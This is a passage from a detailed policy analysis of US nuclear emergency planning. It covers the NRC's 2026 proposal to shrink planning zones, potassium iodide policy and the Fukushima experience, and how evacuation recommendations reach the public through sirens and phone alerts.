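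Critics of the petition wanted evacuation planning to expand. They argued that the petition would weaken a layer of protection and reduce the industry's liability for an accident. They also said that sheltering is too uncertain to replace evacuation, particularly for women, children and fetuses, and that studies should consider thyroid disease as well as deaths. The NRC answered that the federal Price-Anderson Act governs liability and that the petition would not change it. It accepted that some people are more sensitive to radiation, but thought that considering cancer risk without the risks of the protective action would contradict the EPA's principles.

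In another comment, an opponent calculated that a serious meltdown with widespread contamination had occurred somewhere in the world about every seven years. The NRC rejected such averages because plants differ and have become safer over time. But the rate matters less here than either side implied, because once a plant has declared a General Emergency, whether leaving or staying is safer depends on the likely size of the release.

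In July 2025, five years after McKenna filed the petition, the NRC closed the docket and agreed to consider all four issues in its rulemaking, but it did not promise any particular change.

Its reasoning distinguishes short evacuations from long absences. Earlier NRC studies had found that evacuations from fires, floods and other hazards saved lives, but those studies did not follow people who stayed away for months. *Nonradiological Health Consequences from Evacuation and Relocation* (NUREG/CR-7285), which the NRC published in 2021, examined people displaced by various emergencies. According to the NRC, it supports the view that prolonged displacement raises mortality in susceptible groups and harms the physical health of the wider population.

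The distinction is sound for most residents, who can manage a few nights in a motel, but not for the patients at Futaba, who died within days. It also makes the licensee's first recommendation look less harmful than it is, because the recommendation starts an absence from home that only state or local officials can end.

### The EPA's balancing principles

The disagreement with McKenna is mostly about method, because the EPA already accepts his aim. It sets its protective action guides according to three principles, which the NRC summarizes as follows:

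- prevent acute effects, meaning injuries that appear soon after a large dose;
- reduce the risk of chronic effects, chiefly cancer;
- balance protection against other important factors, and make sure that actions bring more benefit than harm.

The first principle justifies acting quickly, because someone close to a large release may have only hours to avoid a fatal dose. The second is less urgent, because the small added risk of cancer builds up with exposure, and people can often avoid much of it by leaving a day later, once officials know where the contamination is. The third requires officials to weigh the drawbacks of protective action but includes no formula for doing so.

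At present, a General Emergency declaration leads to the same prompt recommendation whether the likely danger is acute injury or a slight increase in cancer. NRC staff tried to separate the two cases in their July 2026 proposal.

### The July 2026 proposal

The emergency-planning changes are part of a 553-page rule in which POWER Magazine counted 17 measures, including a new definition of construction and longer licence renewals. The NRC wrote the rule in response to President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which ordered a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations.

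In explaining the proposal, the NRC adopts the EPA's wording that protective actions should bring "more benefit than harm" and cites its 2021 study as evidence that these actions carry risks. It wants to reserve predetermined, prompt action, including immediate evacuation, for the most severe accidents. In other cases, officials would decide based on what was happening at the plant. The NRC considers this approach especially useful when there is ample time or when the aim is to reduce long-term cancer risk.

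However, none of the emergency-planning amendments the NRC describes would add the "more benefit than harm" principle to its regulations, a change it said in 2025 it would consider. The NRC's explanation of the amendments also does not mention McKenna, and the agency had given the follow-up to his petition a different docket number, so it is unclear whether it regards the proposal as its answer to him.

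The main changes concern the size of the zone and the kind of plan a licensee needs.

Section 50.160 of the NRC's rules allows performance-based emergency plans as an alternative to the 16 planning standards and Appendix E. NRC staff first sought approval to develop a voluntary scheme of this kind in 2006, and the agency adopted it in *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023). In presentation slides, the NRC describes the older approach as centred on compliance with detailed requirements and the newer one as centred on capabilities and performance. Large water-cooled reactors cannot currently use section 50.160. The NRC left them out in 2023 because they already had a framework and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing it. Under the proposal, any reactor could use the section, and existing licensees could apply to switch in either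 direction.

The NRC would generally set the planning zone for prompt action at a radius of about 2 to 10 miles, instead of about 10 miles. Reactors producing less than 300 megawatts of heat, roughly a tenth of a large reactor's output, could have a zone that ends at the site boundary. Any applicant could ask for a case-by-case decision. The NRC would also abolish the 50-mile zone for food and water, though plans would still have to cover contaminated food and water.

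The industry had asked for something similar. According to the NRC's summary of a later meeting, the Nuclear Energy Institute called the 10-mile zone for large reactors "unnecessarily conservative" in a February 2025 letter. The NRC supports the smaller zones with newer studies of how severe accidents develop, including those of Peach Bottom and Surry. It notes that the 1 rem figure used to size a zone is a level below which a plant may need no zone, not a limit on doses at the zone's edge.

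The NRC also concedes that dose estimates are imprecise. For doses under 25 rem, the estimated distance at which a given dose occurs can vary by kilometres between calculations, so the uncertainty could be as large as a 2-mile zone. The NRC takes this as a reason not to base zone boundaries on low doses, and it issued draft guidance on handling the uncertainty. The same uncertainty could equally be a reason to draw wider boundaries.

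As further support, the NRC cites the IAEA's recommendation of a precautionary zone of only 3 to 5 kilometres (about 2 to 3 miles) around large reactors. The comparison omits the second zone the IAEA recommends around the same reactors, of roughly 15 to 30 kilometres, in which authorities prepare in advance to shelter or evacuate people urgently.

Applicants would no longer have to submit the response plans of state, local and participating tribal governments, but they would have to coordinate with those governments and tell the NRC how far they had done so. FEMA would not judge whether the coordination was enough. Where a zone extends beyond the site, the NRC would still consider FEMA's findings on the offsite plans. An existing licensee that wanted a smaller zone would need the agreement of the state, local and tribal authorities concerned before applying, whereas counties around a new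 small reactor might only have to be consulted.

Many sites now warn the public with fixed sirens, and vehicles drive set routes to alert people if the sirens fail. FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System can reach mobile phones, radio, television and weather radio at the same time. The NRC reasons that a system with several simultaneous channels does not need a designated backup, and would let the backup requirement depend on the system each state chooses.

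A new plant would still have to complete an emergency exercise before loading fuel or operating, but no longer within a fixed two-year period. The present limit can force a plant to repeat the exercise if construction runs late. A new reactor beside an existing one could count a joint exercise if the two had similar plans. The NRC would also stop requiring licensees to have people from outside the emergency programme review all of it, because the agency considers that its own oversight now serves this purpose. Licensees would still have to review their dealings with state and local governments every year.

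The proposal does not appear to have become final by late November 2026, though the NRC has completed other parts of the overhaul. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes the first major reactor rule finished under the executive order, and National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) covers a rule on licensing hearings published on 3 November. For large reactors, the 10-mile zone and the prompt recommendation remain in force.

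### Better evacuations or fewer of them

Critics of smaller zones draw a different lesson from Fukushima. In *NRC's Risky Rule Change Ignores History* (2023), Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, responded to the rule that created section 50.160. He acknowledged the deaths in the Japanese evacuation but argued that "the remedy for poorly executed evacuations is better emergency planning". He considered planning fairly cheap and expected people with the fewest resources to bear most of the burden of going without it. He also noted that FEMA had expressed concerns about the rule.

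The Japanese evidence largely supports him. If mortality rose nearly threefold in one nursing home and not at all in another, better preparation could probably have saved many residents. Japan's planning zone had a radius of only 8 to 10 kilometres, so when the evacuation reached 20 kilometres, it included places that had never prepared for one. A small zone therefore does not prevent a large evacuation, and may only mean that people outside the zone have to leave without a plan.

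The NRC's answer is that, under the proposal, plans would have to describe suitable actions beyond the zone as well as inside it, and counties would still have their general arrangements for floods and chemical spills. FEMA would still support states and localities even where the NRC no longer required a finding on their plans. It is less clear whether a county would keep a list of ambulances and receiving hospitals for a reactor accident when no licence depends on it.

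Lyman's remedy, good planning, can make the bus journey safer, but it does much less for someone who spends three years in temporary housing away from relatives, doctors and work. Preventing deaths from long displacement means letting people return sooner, or not moving them when the dose they would avoid is small. Planners therefore need both remedies.

Lyman also warned that developers wanted to build reactors in densely populated areas where a timely evacuation might be impossible, a concern that has become more pressing since 2023. The 2026 proposal would keep the preference for sparsely populated sites but allow others if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified them. In a densely populated area, a site-boundary zone would depend almost entirely on the claim that the reactor cannot produce a large release.

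The State Attorneys General (2026) also filed a joint comment on the proposal on 31 August, acknowledging the importance of nuclear power and stressing their interest in public confidence in its safety. Illinois, which gets more than half its electricity from 11 reactors, has its own Office of Nuclear Safety to monitor them. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Opposes Trump Administration's Rapid and Drastic Overhaul* announced that the state had joined a coalition opposing two NRC proposals. One would raise the radiation doses that workers and the public may legally receive. These limits are separate from emergency doses, but raising them may affect how far residents trust an instruction to stay indoors.

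The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that favours new reactors, asked for 30 more days to comment, until 30 September. It cited the rule's length, the other proposals open at the same time and the 42 questions NRC staff wanted answered. In a summary of its later comment, the alliance's Miranda McGuire called for more efficient regulation but insisted that guardrails must remain.

### Who can revise the trigger

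The rules and the plant's procedure are based on a comparison, made before any emergency, of the harms and benefits of moving residents. If that comparison understates the harm, every crew that follows the procedure correctly will repeat the error.

The EPA, the NRC, the licensees and state and local officials would have to work together to correct it. A commenter on McKenna's petition suggested raising the dose guides to 10 rem and aligning them with the doses used in reactor design. The NRC ruled this outside the petition's scope, partly because only the EPA can change the guides, which set how much radiation justifies a recommendation. The NRC can decide when a recommendation goes out automatically.

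Licensees recalculate evacuation times every ten years, but there appears to be no similar schedule for reviewing the judgement that evacuation is worth the harm it causes. The NRC has revisited that judgement after an accident, a private petition or a presidential order. Each can be a good reason to reopen a rule, but none ensures that new evidence is reviewed when it arrives. The NRC published its study of displacement in 2021 and, in 2026, proposed changes that cite it.

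Independent scrutiny may also shrink. A rule published on 17 November 2026 would limit the NRC's reactor safety advisers, who had backed the revision of Supplement 3, to legally required reviews and novel or noteworthy safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The accompanying notice excludes offsite emergency preparedness from their reviews. They would also lose the right to recommend a new rule and receive a response within 90 days, though the commissioners could still ask them for a particular study. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

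Planners need to know how mortality among evacuees varies with frailty, quality of transport and time away from home, which a total number of deaths does not show. They can then compare that mortality with a realistic range of the radiation doses avoided. On the Japanese evidence, the best plan may well give different people different instructions. Most residents near the plant would leave at once, while a hospital with adequate shelter, staff and supplies would keep its patients indoors until suitable ambulances and beds were ready. Changing the radius of the zone would not separate the patients from their healthy neighbours, because both groups are the same distance from the reactor.

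## When potassium iodide is added

If Alabama orders protective action near a nuclear plant, its plan calls for people confined to institutions, such as hospital patients, to stay indoors with the air intakes closed and take potassium iodide (KI). Kansas's policy is not to give KI to the public. Federal rules let each state decide whether to add the drug to evacuation and sheltering.

### How KI works and when to take it

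Once KI has filled the thyroid with ordinary iodine, most of the radioactive iodine that a person breathes in or swallows leaves the body in urine. KI does not protect against other radioactive elements, such as caesium, or against radiation from the plume or the ground.

In 2000, Pat Zanzonico and David Becker calculated how much KI reduces the thyroid's dose from a single intake of iodine-131, the main isotope of concern. The reduction depends on when people take KI and how much iodine they normally eat.

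| When a person takes KI | Reduction with enough iodine in the diet | Reduction with too little |
|---|---|---|
| 96 hours or more before exposure | None of significance | None of significance |
| Up to 48 hours before | Almost complete | Almost complete |
| 2 hours after | 80 percent | 65 percent |
| 8 hours after | 40 percent | 15 percent |
| 16 hours or more after | Little | Little |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Potassium Iodide as a Thyroid Blocking Agent in Radiation Emergencies* (2001) gives similar but less precise advice. The FDA advises taking KI before or as the plume arrives, though it may still help substantially 3 or 4 hours after exposure. The FDA expects each dose to protect for about 24 hours. If a release lasts for days, even a late tablet keeps the thyroid from absorbing some of the radioactive iodine people have yet to inhale.

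Officials seldom know when the worst of a release will come. NRC's *Evaluation of Implementation Strategies for Potassium Iodide* describes a Japanese accident model in which the main release came 9 hours after the first one, and people who took KI at 9 hours received the lowest thyroid dose. Since nobody could predict the main release, the modellers suggested timing KI by the plant's emergency action level. KI would then be timed more like evacuation, but a General Emergency can precede a release by more than a day, and the first tablet might wear off. People could take another, but the FDA advises against repeat doses for newborns and for pregnant or breastfeeding women. It wants those groups to have priority for evacuation and sheltering instead.

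### Doses and thresholds

The FDA's 2001 thresholds remain its current guidance. They refer to the projected dose to the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

| Group | Take KI if the thyroid dose may exceed | Amount of KI |
|---|---|---|
| Adults over 40 | 500 rem | 130 mg |
| Adults over 18, up to 40 | 10 rem | 130 mg |
| Pregnant or breastfeeding women | 5 rem | 130 mg |
| Over 12, up to 18 | 5 rem | 65 mg, or 130 mg if close to adult size |
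| Over 3, up to 12 | 5 rem | 65 mg |
| Over 1 month, up to 3 years | 5 rem | 32 mg |
| Birth to 1 month | 5 rem | 16 mg |

The threshold for people over 40 is as high as 500 rem because their risk of thyroid cancer from radiation is very small. At that dose, potassium iodide is given to prevent an underactive thyroid.

Few counties could sort evacuees into these groups during an accident. The EPA's single guide of 5 rem avoids the problem, and the agency advises officials to calculate the dose for a one-year-old, the age group likely to receive the most. FDA's *KI dose* also accepts 5 rem for everyone if separate thresholds are impractical. Using 5 rem for everyone would mean offering KI to 60-year-olds at a hundredth of the dose at which the FDA thinks they need it. In CDC's *Potassium Iodide (KI)*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends the drug only for people under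 40 and for pregnant or breastfeeding women.

A thyroid dose of 5 rem is much less serious than a whole-body dose of 5 rem. Under the international weighting system behind the EPA's guides, the thyroid dose adds about 0.25 rem to the whole-body figure (5 × 0.05), well below the 1 rem at which the EPA advises officials to start evacuation or sheltering. Children could therefore qualify for KI in places where nobody needs to leave.

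The FDA derived its thresholds from data on the 1986 Chernobyl accident, after which thyroid cancer among the youngest children rose 30- to 60-fold in some regions. The best evidence on side effects comes from Poland, where about 10.5 million children and 7 million adults took KI that year. About 1 percent developed a rash, and up to 2 percent of children had stomach trouble. Of 3,214 newborns doctors followed, 12 had a temporary fall in thyroid function.

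Poland provides less evidence on whether KI prevented cancer, because radiation doses there were lower than in Belarus and the country also restricted contaminated milk. According to the NRC, some studies found no significant rise in thyroid cancer even among Polish children who didn't take KI. The case for KI is based mainly on its well-established ability to block the thyroid's uptake of radioactive iodine.

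### Peter Crane's petition

In September 1995, Peter Crane, an NRC lawyer who had survived thyroid cancer, petitioned the agency on his own behalf to have every plant's emergency plan include potassium iodide (KI) for the public, alongside evacuation and sheltering. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had recommended stockpiling KI, but since 1985 federal policy had recommended it only for emergency workers and people in institutions.

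NRC's *Consideration of Potassium Iodide in Emergency Plans* (2001) describes what followed. In June 1997 the NRC backed a federal offer to buy tablets for any state that asked. Partly because of the offer, Crane reduced his request that November, asking only that planners be required to consider KI. The NRC agreed in 1998, but in April 1999 it withdrew the money and proposed regional stockpiles instead. FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, objected that these would complicate preparedness because someone would have to transport a time-critical drug from a distant store. Crane asked the NRC to return to his original petition. In December 2000 the NRC restored its offer to the states and dropped the regional stockpiles. The rule requiring planners to consider KI took effect in April 2001.

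The Code of Federal Regulations still requires planners to have considered KI "as a supplement" to evacuation and sheltering, "as appropriate". States have to do very little to comply. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Potassium Iodide*, officials should at least read the rule and the federal guidance and "briefly deliberate" on their position.

Supporters of potassium iodide argued that evacuation could fail because a blizzard or an earthquake might close the roads, or summer visitors near the Seabrook plant might sit in traffic for hours. They also pointed out that the tablets were cheap and that Chernobyl had shown that radioactive iodine could harm children.

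The opponents included utilities, state agencies and the association of state emergency managers. Their main argument was that evacuation protects the whole body, while KI protects only the thyroid. Some states feared that people with tablets would feel safe and not evacuate. Others said they had already considered the drug and did not need a federal rule requiring them to do so.

The NRC replied that the choice was between evacuating with KI and evacuating without it, not between KI and evacuation. This is right for people who already have tablets at home, but less so for those who would have to go out to get them. Brookhaven National Laboratory concluded in a study for New York City that collecting KI from schools and firehouses would expose people to more radiation on the way.

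Opponents of the rule were also right that most of the thyroid exposure from Chernobyl came from contaminated milk, which authorities can take off the market. But people close to a damaged plant may inhale a good deal of radioactive iodine before anyone tests the milk.

Another 24 letters asked the NRC to make KI mandatory, because some states might otherwise fail to protect their residents. The NRC refused because it thought that evacuation and sheltering already gave adequate protection and that local conditions varied too much for a single national rule. Requiring KI would also have been hard to reconcile with its position that plans without the drug were adequate.

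### What the states do

In the NRC's review of public records, 24 states have potassium iodide (KI) programmes. Seventeen supply KI both before and after an accident, and seven only afterwards. The other 26 states and the District of Columbia have no programme, in most cases because the NRC found no plant close enough. Georgia, Missouri and Nebraska provide KI for emergency workers but not for the public. These counts are approximate because the review contains errors. Its New Hampshire entry describes a plant in Missouri, and it lists Wisconsin as having no plant nearby, although the Point Beach plant is in the state.

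Three state plans, as the review summarizes them, show how much the arrangements differ:

| State | Who may receive KI | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | People in institutions, then evacuees | For evacuees, probable exposure leading to a thyroid dose above 5 rem | State health officer |
| Mississippi | Emergency workers, hospitals, nursing homes, livestock farmers and some others; evacuees in shelters | For evacuees, a rapidly escalating accident | State health officer, for evacuees |
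| Kansas | Not the general public | None; the policy is to evacuate people before exposure | State policy, set in advance |

The licensee has a smaller role in decisions about KI than in decisions to evacuate. The NRC says only that a plant's recommendation "may include" KI. The Tennessee Valley Authority has used notification forms that advise officials, including those in Alabama, to consider KI in accordance with the state plan. In Mississippi, the state health officer would still have to authorize supplying KI to evacuees after a similar recommendation. A Kansas licensee that recommended KI for the public would contradict state policy. New York's plants, by contrast, have used a form that combines the recommendation to evacuate with one to carry out the state's KI plan.

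Alabama's dose condition also slows the decision. A licensee can recommend evacuation based on plant conditions alone, but Alabama's health officer needs some estimate of how much radioactive iodine evacuees have inhaled. Virginia likewise recommends KI at its evacuation centres once the projected thyroid dose exceeds 5 rem. Someone who was exposed to the plume at 17:00 and received a tablet at such a centre at 20:00 would get somewhat less than the 80 percent protection in the first table. That is still worth having, though a tablet at home could have given almost complete protection.

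Handing out tablets in advance avoids the delay if people collect and keep them. In Michigan, only 5.3 percent of eligible households redeemed their vouchers, and nearly half of surveyed voucher users did not know when to take the drug or which part of the body it protects. In New Jersey, the share of homes with tablets ranged from 1 percent to 60 percent across areas. But 95 percent of 421 recipients there said about two and a half years later that they knew where their tablets were. The larger problem seems to be getting people to collect the tablets.

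Federal funding for KI is due to end by fiscal year 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC to End Funding for Potassium Iodide Tablet Stockpile Distribution* (2026). After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC offered KI to the 34 states with people living within 10 miles of a reactor (NRC's *Potassium Iodide*). It had planned to supply each state once, but in 2009 it agreed to keep replacing the stocks, at an estimated $4 million to $5 million every six years (Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC to continue offering potassium iodide for emergencies* (2009)). The NRC had always treated the funding as an exception to its policy that state and local governments pay for their own planning. Divided among 24 states, the 2009 estimate comes to roughly $30,000 per state per year, which a state or its licensees could easily afford. But a state that already doubts the value of KI will have one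 more reason to drop it.

### Fukushima

Japan had potassium iodide tablets in stock when the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, but it had not given them to residents in advance. Under Japan's plans, the Nuclear Safety Commission would advise the national emergency headquarters, which would decide when people should take the tablets and instruct the prefecture and the towns.

On 13 March the commission advised giving KI to people whose contamination exceeded a screening level. Official investigators later found that this advice never reached the local officials who needed it. Communications were poor after the earthquake, and on 15 March the government's local headquarters had to move from Okuma, close to the reactors, to Fukushima City. On 16 March the local headquarters issued a KI instruction for people leaving the 20-kilometre zone. By then the prefecture believed everyone had left,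 and it did not pass the instruction on. The Japanese parliament's investigation found that the governor had the authority to tell people to take KI but did not do so.

Four towns gave out KI without waiting for an instruction. Futaba, Okuma and Tomioka, all close to the plant, gave it to some of their evacuees. Miharu was about 50 kilometres west of the plant, outside the evacuation zone. On 15 March its officials learned that the wind would blow from the reactors and that rain was likely, so they handed out tablets and told residents under 40 to take them. The prefecture told the town to take the tablets back because the national government had given no instruction, but the town refused. The city of Iwaki also distributed KI but told residents to wait for an instruction before taking it.

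The town of Miharu distributed potassium iodide tablets to 94.9 percent of its children, but only 63.5 percent of the children took them, according to a study summarized by the NRC. Uptake was lowest among children under 3, who are among the most sensitive to radioactive iodine. Parents who withheld the tablets were mostly worried about the drug's safety. The town found no symptoms of side effects.

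Probably few if any of these children needed potassium iodide. Thyroid measurements in the prefecture soon after the accident found no child with a dose as high as 50 millisieverts (5 rem), the American threshold. But the measurements covered only about 1,100 children, and Miharu's officials could not have known the result on 15 March. Giving out a cheap and fairly safe drug was a reasonable decision based on the wind and rain forecast they had.

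Japan has since begun distributing tablets in advance to people living within 5 kilometres of a reactor. In the first distribution, in Kagoshima Prefecture in 2014, 132 of the area's 4,715 residents needed a doctor's assessment, mainly to rule out a risk of side effects. Such checks would be hard to fit into an evacuation. Japanese guidelines now also call for officials to tell people in this zone to take KI when ordering evacuation at a General Emergency, without waiting for a dose estimate.

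## From the recommendation to an order the public receives

A licensee sends its recommendation to the state and counties on a notification form, usually a single page. The form records the plant's name, the emergency class, the time of the declaration, the wind direction, any release under way, the areas where people should evacuate or shelter, and whether the message is part of a drill. Someone on shift reads the form over a dedicated telephone line, or sends it electronically and confirms receipt by voice. State and county warning points, often 911 or police dispatch centres, have someone on duty at all hours to receive it.

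The duty officer then checks that the message is genuine. The NRC and FEMA's joint handbook requires a means of verification but leaves the details to the licensee and the governments. An officer might call back on a number already on file or ask for a code word. This takes a minute or two, a delay worth accepting to avoid evacuating a town because of a hoax or a misread drill message.

Duty officers seldom have the authority to order an evacuation, so they contact the officials who do. According to NRC's *State and Local Response Actions*, these officials may be at several facilities, and more than one state and several local governments may share authority around a plant. The officials and their radiation specialists therefore confer by telephone, with someone from the licensee available to answer questions about the reactor. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the sirens are in three counties,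 each in a different state. If those counties acted separately, people a few miles apart could hear opposite instructions.

The call also lets local officials ask about things the form leaves out. The Connecticut newspaper The Day followed an exercise at the Millstone plant from East Lyme's command centre. On a conference call, a state radiation official recommended KI for the public in the zones closest to the plant. He confirmed that no such guidance existed for emergency workers in those zones, although all of East Lyme's public safety facilities are there.

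### Who makes the decision

In Connecticut, the governor makes the decision. The state's *Alert and Notification* describes broadcasts from the state emergency operations centre and a joint media centre staffed by the governor's press secretary, a state communications team and liaisons from Millstone. In the exercise, an East Lyme official saw the town's job as passing on what "the governor is saying".

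In New York, the chief executive of each county around a plant normally decides, using emergency powers that state law gives local governments, but the governor can declare a state disaster emergency and have the state take charge. The South Carolina Emergency Management Division's *South Carolina Operational Radiological Emergency Response Plan* (2024) treats the response outside the plant as a county operation that the state guides and supplies, but state law lets the governor compel an evacuation. A state agency can also make part of the decision, as Alabama's health officer does for KI.

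A governor can give one instruction for the whole zone, and the duty officer has to reach only one person. County executives know their roads and police better, but two or three of them have to agree, and any of them may be unreachable.

Federal rules set no default order for when officials cannot confer in time. The licensee's recommendation is the obvious choice, but someone with authority still has to adopt it. Supplement 3 leaves decision-making protocols to states, tribes and local governments, so any default has to come from their plans. It is unclear whether Connecticut, New York or South Carolina has a default. Plans commonly name deputies who can act for an absent official, but that does not resolve a disagreement between two executives.

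A state could adopt the licensee's recommendation automatically after, say, ten minutes without a decision. That would help most in a rapid accident, but it would also let a private company's advice become a public order without an official's approval, and a governor may reasonably object to that. Some plans set lesser steps in advance. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Radiological Annex* has a section on state and county measures for each emergency class, so officials there don't have to work out their preparations during the accident.

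### Why officials may depart from the recommendation

Besides the weather and evacuation times, the NRC expects officials to consider how well local buildings shield people, how quickly the accident is developing and how long a release will last. The licensee has useful information on the last two, but it is unlikely to know whether schools have just let out or whether the main reception centre has power.

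Officials may also want an instruction that residents can follow without studying a map. If the recommended area ends halfway through a town, evacuating the whole town may be simpler. A county may extend its evacuation because a state across the river from it has already evacuated its side.

Such changes usually mean more evacuation. Officials may regard this as the cautious choice, but it is cautious only if the extra cars do not delay the people closest to the plant.

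### Precautions at a Site Area Emergency

Officials can start some of the slowest tasks one class earlier, at a Site Area Emergency. Besides sounding the sirens and closing schools and parks, some sites have committed to clearing beaches or other recreation areas at this stage.

Under Gaston County's *Nuclear / Radiological Incident Checklist*, county staff contact the broadcast stations, arrange shelters and decontamination stations "in anticipation of evacuation", and prepare to move schoolchildren if officials recommend it. They also coordinate with the plant, state and federal agencies and their neighbours.

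Closing a school early is easy to reverse and gives buses time to make a second trip for people without cars. But Supplement 3 warns that children with mobile phones will probably tell their families about a school evacuation before the buses arrive, and that some parents will drive over to collect them. Officials therefore need to explain the school plan to parents beforehand, or parents' cars will fill the roads that the early closure was meant to keep clear.

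If the first declaration is a General Emergency, officials have no time to take precautions before the evacuation and have to begin both together.

### Sirens, phones and loudspeakers

For decades, most plants relied on pole-mounted sirens, which signal that people should turn on a radio or television. A siren can wake people and reach anyone outdoors within earshot, but it cannot convey whether they should leave or stay. Many sites are now replacing sirens with wireless alerts that sound an alarm on mobile phones and include a short instruction. The alerts pass through FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System. Thousands of federal, state, tribal and local bodies are authorized to use it, according to the federal communications regulator (FCC, 2026).

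| Plant | Change |
|---|---|
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Wireless alerts primary since April 2025 |
| Prairie Island, Minnesota | Sirens retired from nuclear warning in August 2025 |
| Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania | Nearly 120 sirens due to give way to the new system by the beginning of 2027 |

FEMA (2024) scheduled a public meeting and an exercise of the new system at Susquehanna for May 2024, eleven months before the system took effect. Duryea Borough's *Emergency Notification System Announcement* (2025) says that wireless alerts are used first there, followed by CodeRED, a commercial notification service, as the backup, and then by route alerting, in which crews drive through the area to warn people. Howell (2026) reports that the Beaver Valley plant will remove all the old sirens.

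FEMA approves any method that meets its design objectives. According to *Alert and Notifications*, a conference presentation to emergency planners by FEMA's Joshua Barnes (2024), the system must meet the 15-minute target, and the first alert must cover essentially everyone within 5 miles. Governments then have 45 minutes to reach people elsewhere in the zone who may have missed the first alert. They must also plan for every way the system could fail, including total failure.

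In national tests in 2018 and 2023, about 90 percent of mobile phones received the alert in under 15 seconds. No siren network could deliver an instruction to so many people so quickly. But at that rate, about 8,000 people in a zone of 80,000 would depend on a neighbour, a later delivery or the backup, and 45 minutes is a long time to wait for a backup in a rapid accident. Some people also have no phone or signal, or have opted out of alerts.

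Barnes also raised internet disruption and network congestion as questions for planners, and recommended activating several methods at once instead of waiting for one to fail. In the Millstone exercise, a siren failed in the north of East Lyme seven minutes after officials heard of the simulated release, and the town had to send fire trucks with loudspeakers.

Removing sirens has drawbacks largely unrelated to nuclear accidents. Near Prairie Island, the sirens also warn of severe weather, and Vasa Township's *Sirens To Be Removed* tells residents to find another source of weather warnings. VDEM's *Virginia’s Nuclear Power Stations Transition from Siren Warning System* says that internal tests that do not reach the public's phones will replace the quarterly siren tests. This spares people a nuisance but removes a regular reminder that they live near a reactor.

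NEW Media's *Point Beach courts disaster, sirens off*, a guest column by a critic of a Wisconsin plant, objects to losing the familiar sirens. The criticism is strongest for people who sleep with their phones off or don't own one. Keeping the sirens alongside phone alerts would probably be safest, though they would need continued funding.

Rules for the alerts may also change. In July 2026, the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) sought comments on proposals to make phone and broadcast alerts more resilient and flexible.

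### What the message must contain

FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* (2001) revised the required content of the first message to the public. FEMA's evaluators look for the government body and official responsible for the message, a statement that there is an emergency at the named plant, a reference to the emergency brochure or similar material, and a request to stay tuned. A message could meet this minimum without instructing anyone to evacuate or go indoors.

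Supplement 3 has a longer list for the messages that follow. Officials should explain who should leave, when, and where to go. They should tell people who are sheltering how long they may have to stay indoors, and that they will be told if they have to leave. Drivers need to know whether to leave the zone or enter a nearby building. If officials recommend KI, they should add that anyone who cannot find their tablets should still be safe.

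Much of this does not fit on a phone. A wireless alert has at most 360 characters, and Barnes reported that 83 percent of smartphones could receive the full length. An alert for an invented plant might read:

> Example County: Emergency at Smith nuclear plant. Zones A, B: EVACUATE NOW to Central High School, Route 9 north. Zones C, D: go indoors, close windows and stay in. All other zones: stay off roads and prepare. Do not collect children from school; buses will take them. No car? Ask a neighbor or call 555-0100. Radio 98.1 FM.

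This message uses 324 characters and gives most people a first step. It does not help people who do not know their zone, such as visitors. County staff can reduce this problem by sending different messages to different areas. Barnes also listed a map showing the phone's position as one of the FCC's next steps.

Language is another limit. The 2015 edition of FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* required translated brochures where more than 10,000 people, or 5 percent of voting-age citizens, in a county or similar area spoke another language. The standard Barnes presented with the 2023 edition is 1,000 people or 5 percent, whichever is less. He said communities with below-average literacy might need other ways to reach people who cannot read a text alert. FEMA is preparing another edition for 2027, according to CBRNE Central, which covers emergency preparedness.

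Staff can write most of each script in advance, leaving blanks for the zones and times. The FEMA manual requires the scripts to match the maps, routes and relocation centres in the brochure. It also notes that radio and television stations make the final decision on whether to carry a state or county's emergency message. A county therefore needs an agreement with its local stations before an accident.

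### Roads, buses and reception centres

Once the instruction goes out, police direct traffic at busy junctions and turn back drivers heading into the evacuated area. Bus drivers follow set routes to pick up people without cars. Some zones may have thousands of people without cars, so Supplement 3 calls for officials to urge them to find a lift with a neighbour or relative first. Those who take a bus need to know where it stops, what to bring, how long they may wait, and why it is safe to wait outdoors when officials have just told other people to shut their windows.

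Evacuees drive or ride to a reception centre, where staff check them for contamination, help them wash if necessary and register them so that relatives can find them. The joint handbook calls for relocation centres at least 5 miles, and preferably 10, beyond the edge of the 10-mile zone, so other counties have to take part. Anderson County Sheriff's Office's *Nuclear Power Stations* lists seven planning areas around South Carolina's Oconee plant whose evacuees the county would shelter. Dominion Energy's *Millstone Power Station Preparedness* tells residents to find out which host community will receive them.

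FEMA usually assumes for planning that a fifth of the zone's population will come to be checked, and that staff should finish within about 12 hours. With 80,000 people in the zone, that means 16,000 evacuees, or about 22 a minute. The queues could grow very long if every town evacuated at once, or if people from outside the zone also came.

### Three Mile Island, 30 March 1979

Pennsylvania had almost none of this when the Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979. The operator, Metropolitan Edison, declared a general emergency that morning, but without an agreed recommendation. It also quickly lost the state's trust. TMIA's *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by a local campaign group, includes a briefing at which state officials told reporters that the company had "given you and us conflicting information".

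Two days later, operators released radioactive gas while moving it between tanks. A helicopter above the plant's vent stack measured 1,200 millirem (1.2 rem) per hour. By coincidence, an official at the NRC's headquarters near Washington had just calculated that people on the ground outside the plant would receive the same dose rate if a set of gas tanks was venting. His colleagues took the helicopter reading as confirmation, although it had been taken above the stack and not at ground level. An hour at that rate on the ground would have exceeded the dose at which the EPA now advises officials to begin evacuating.

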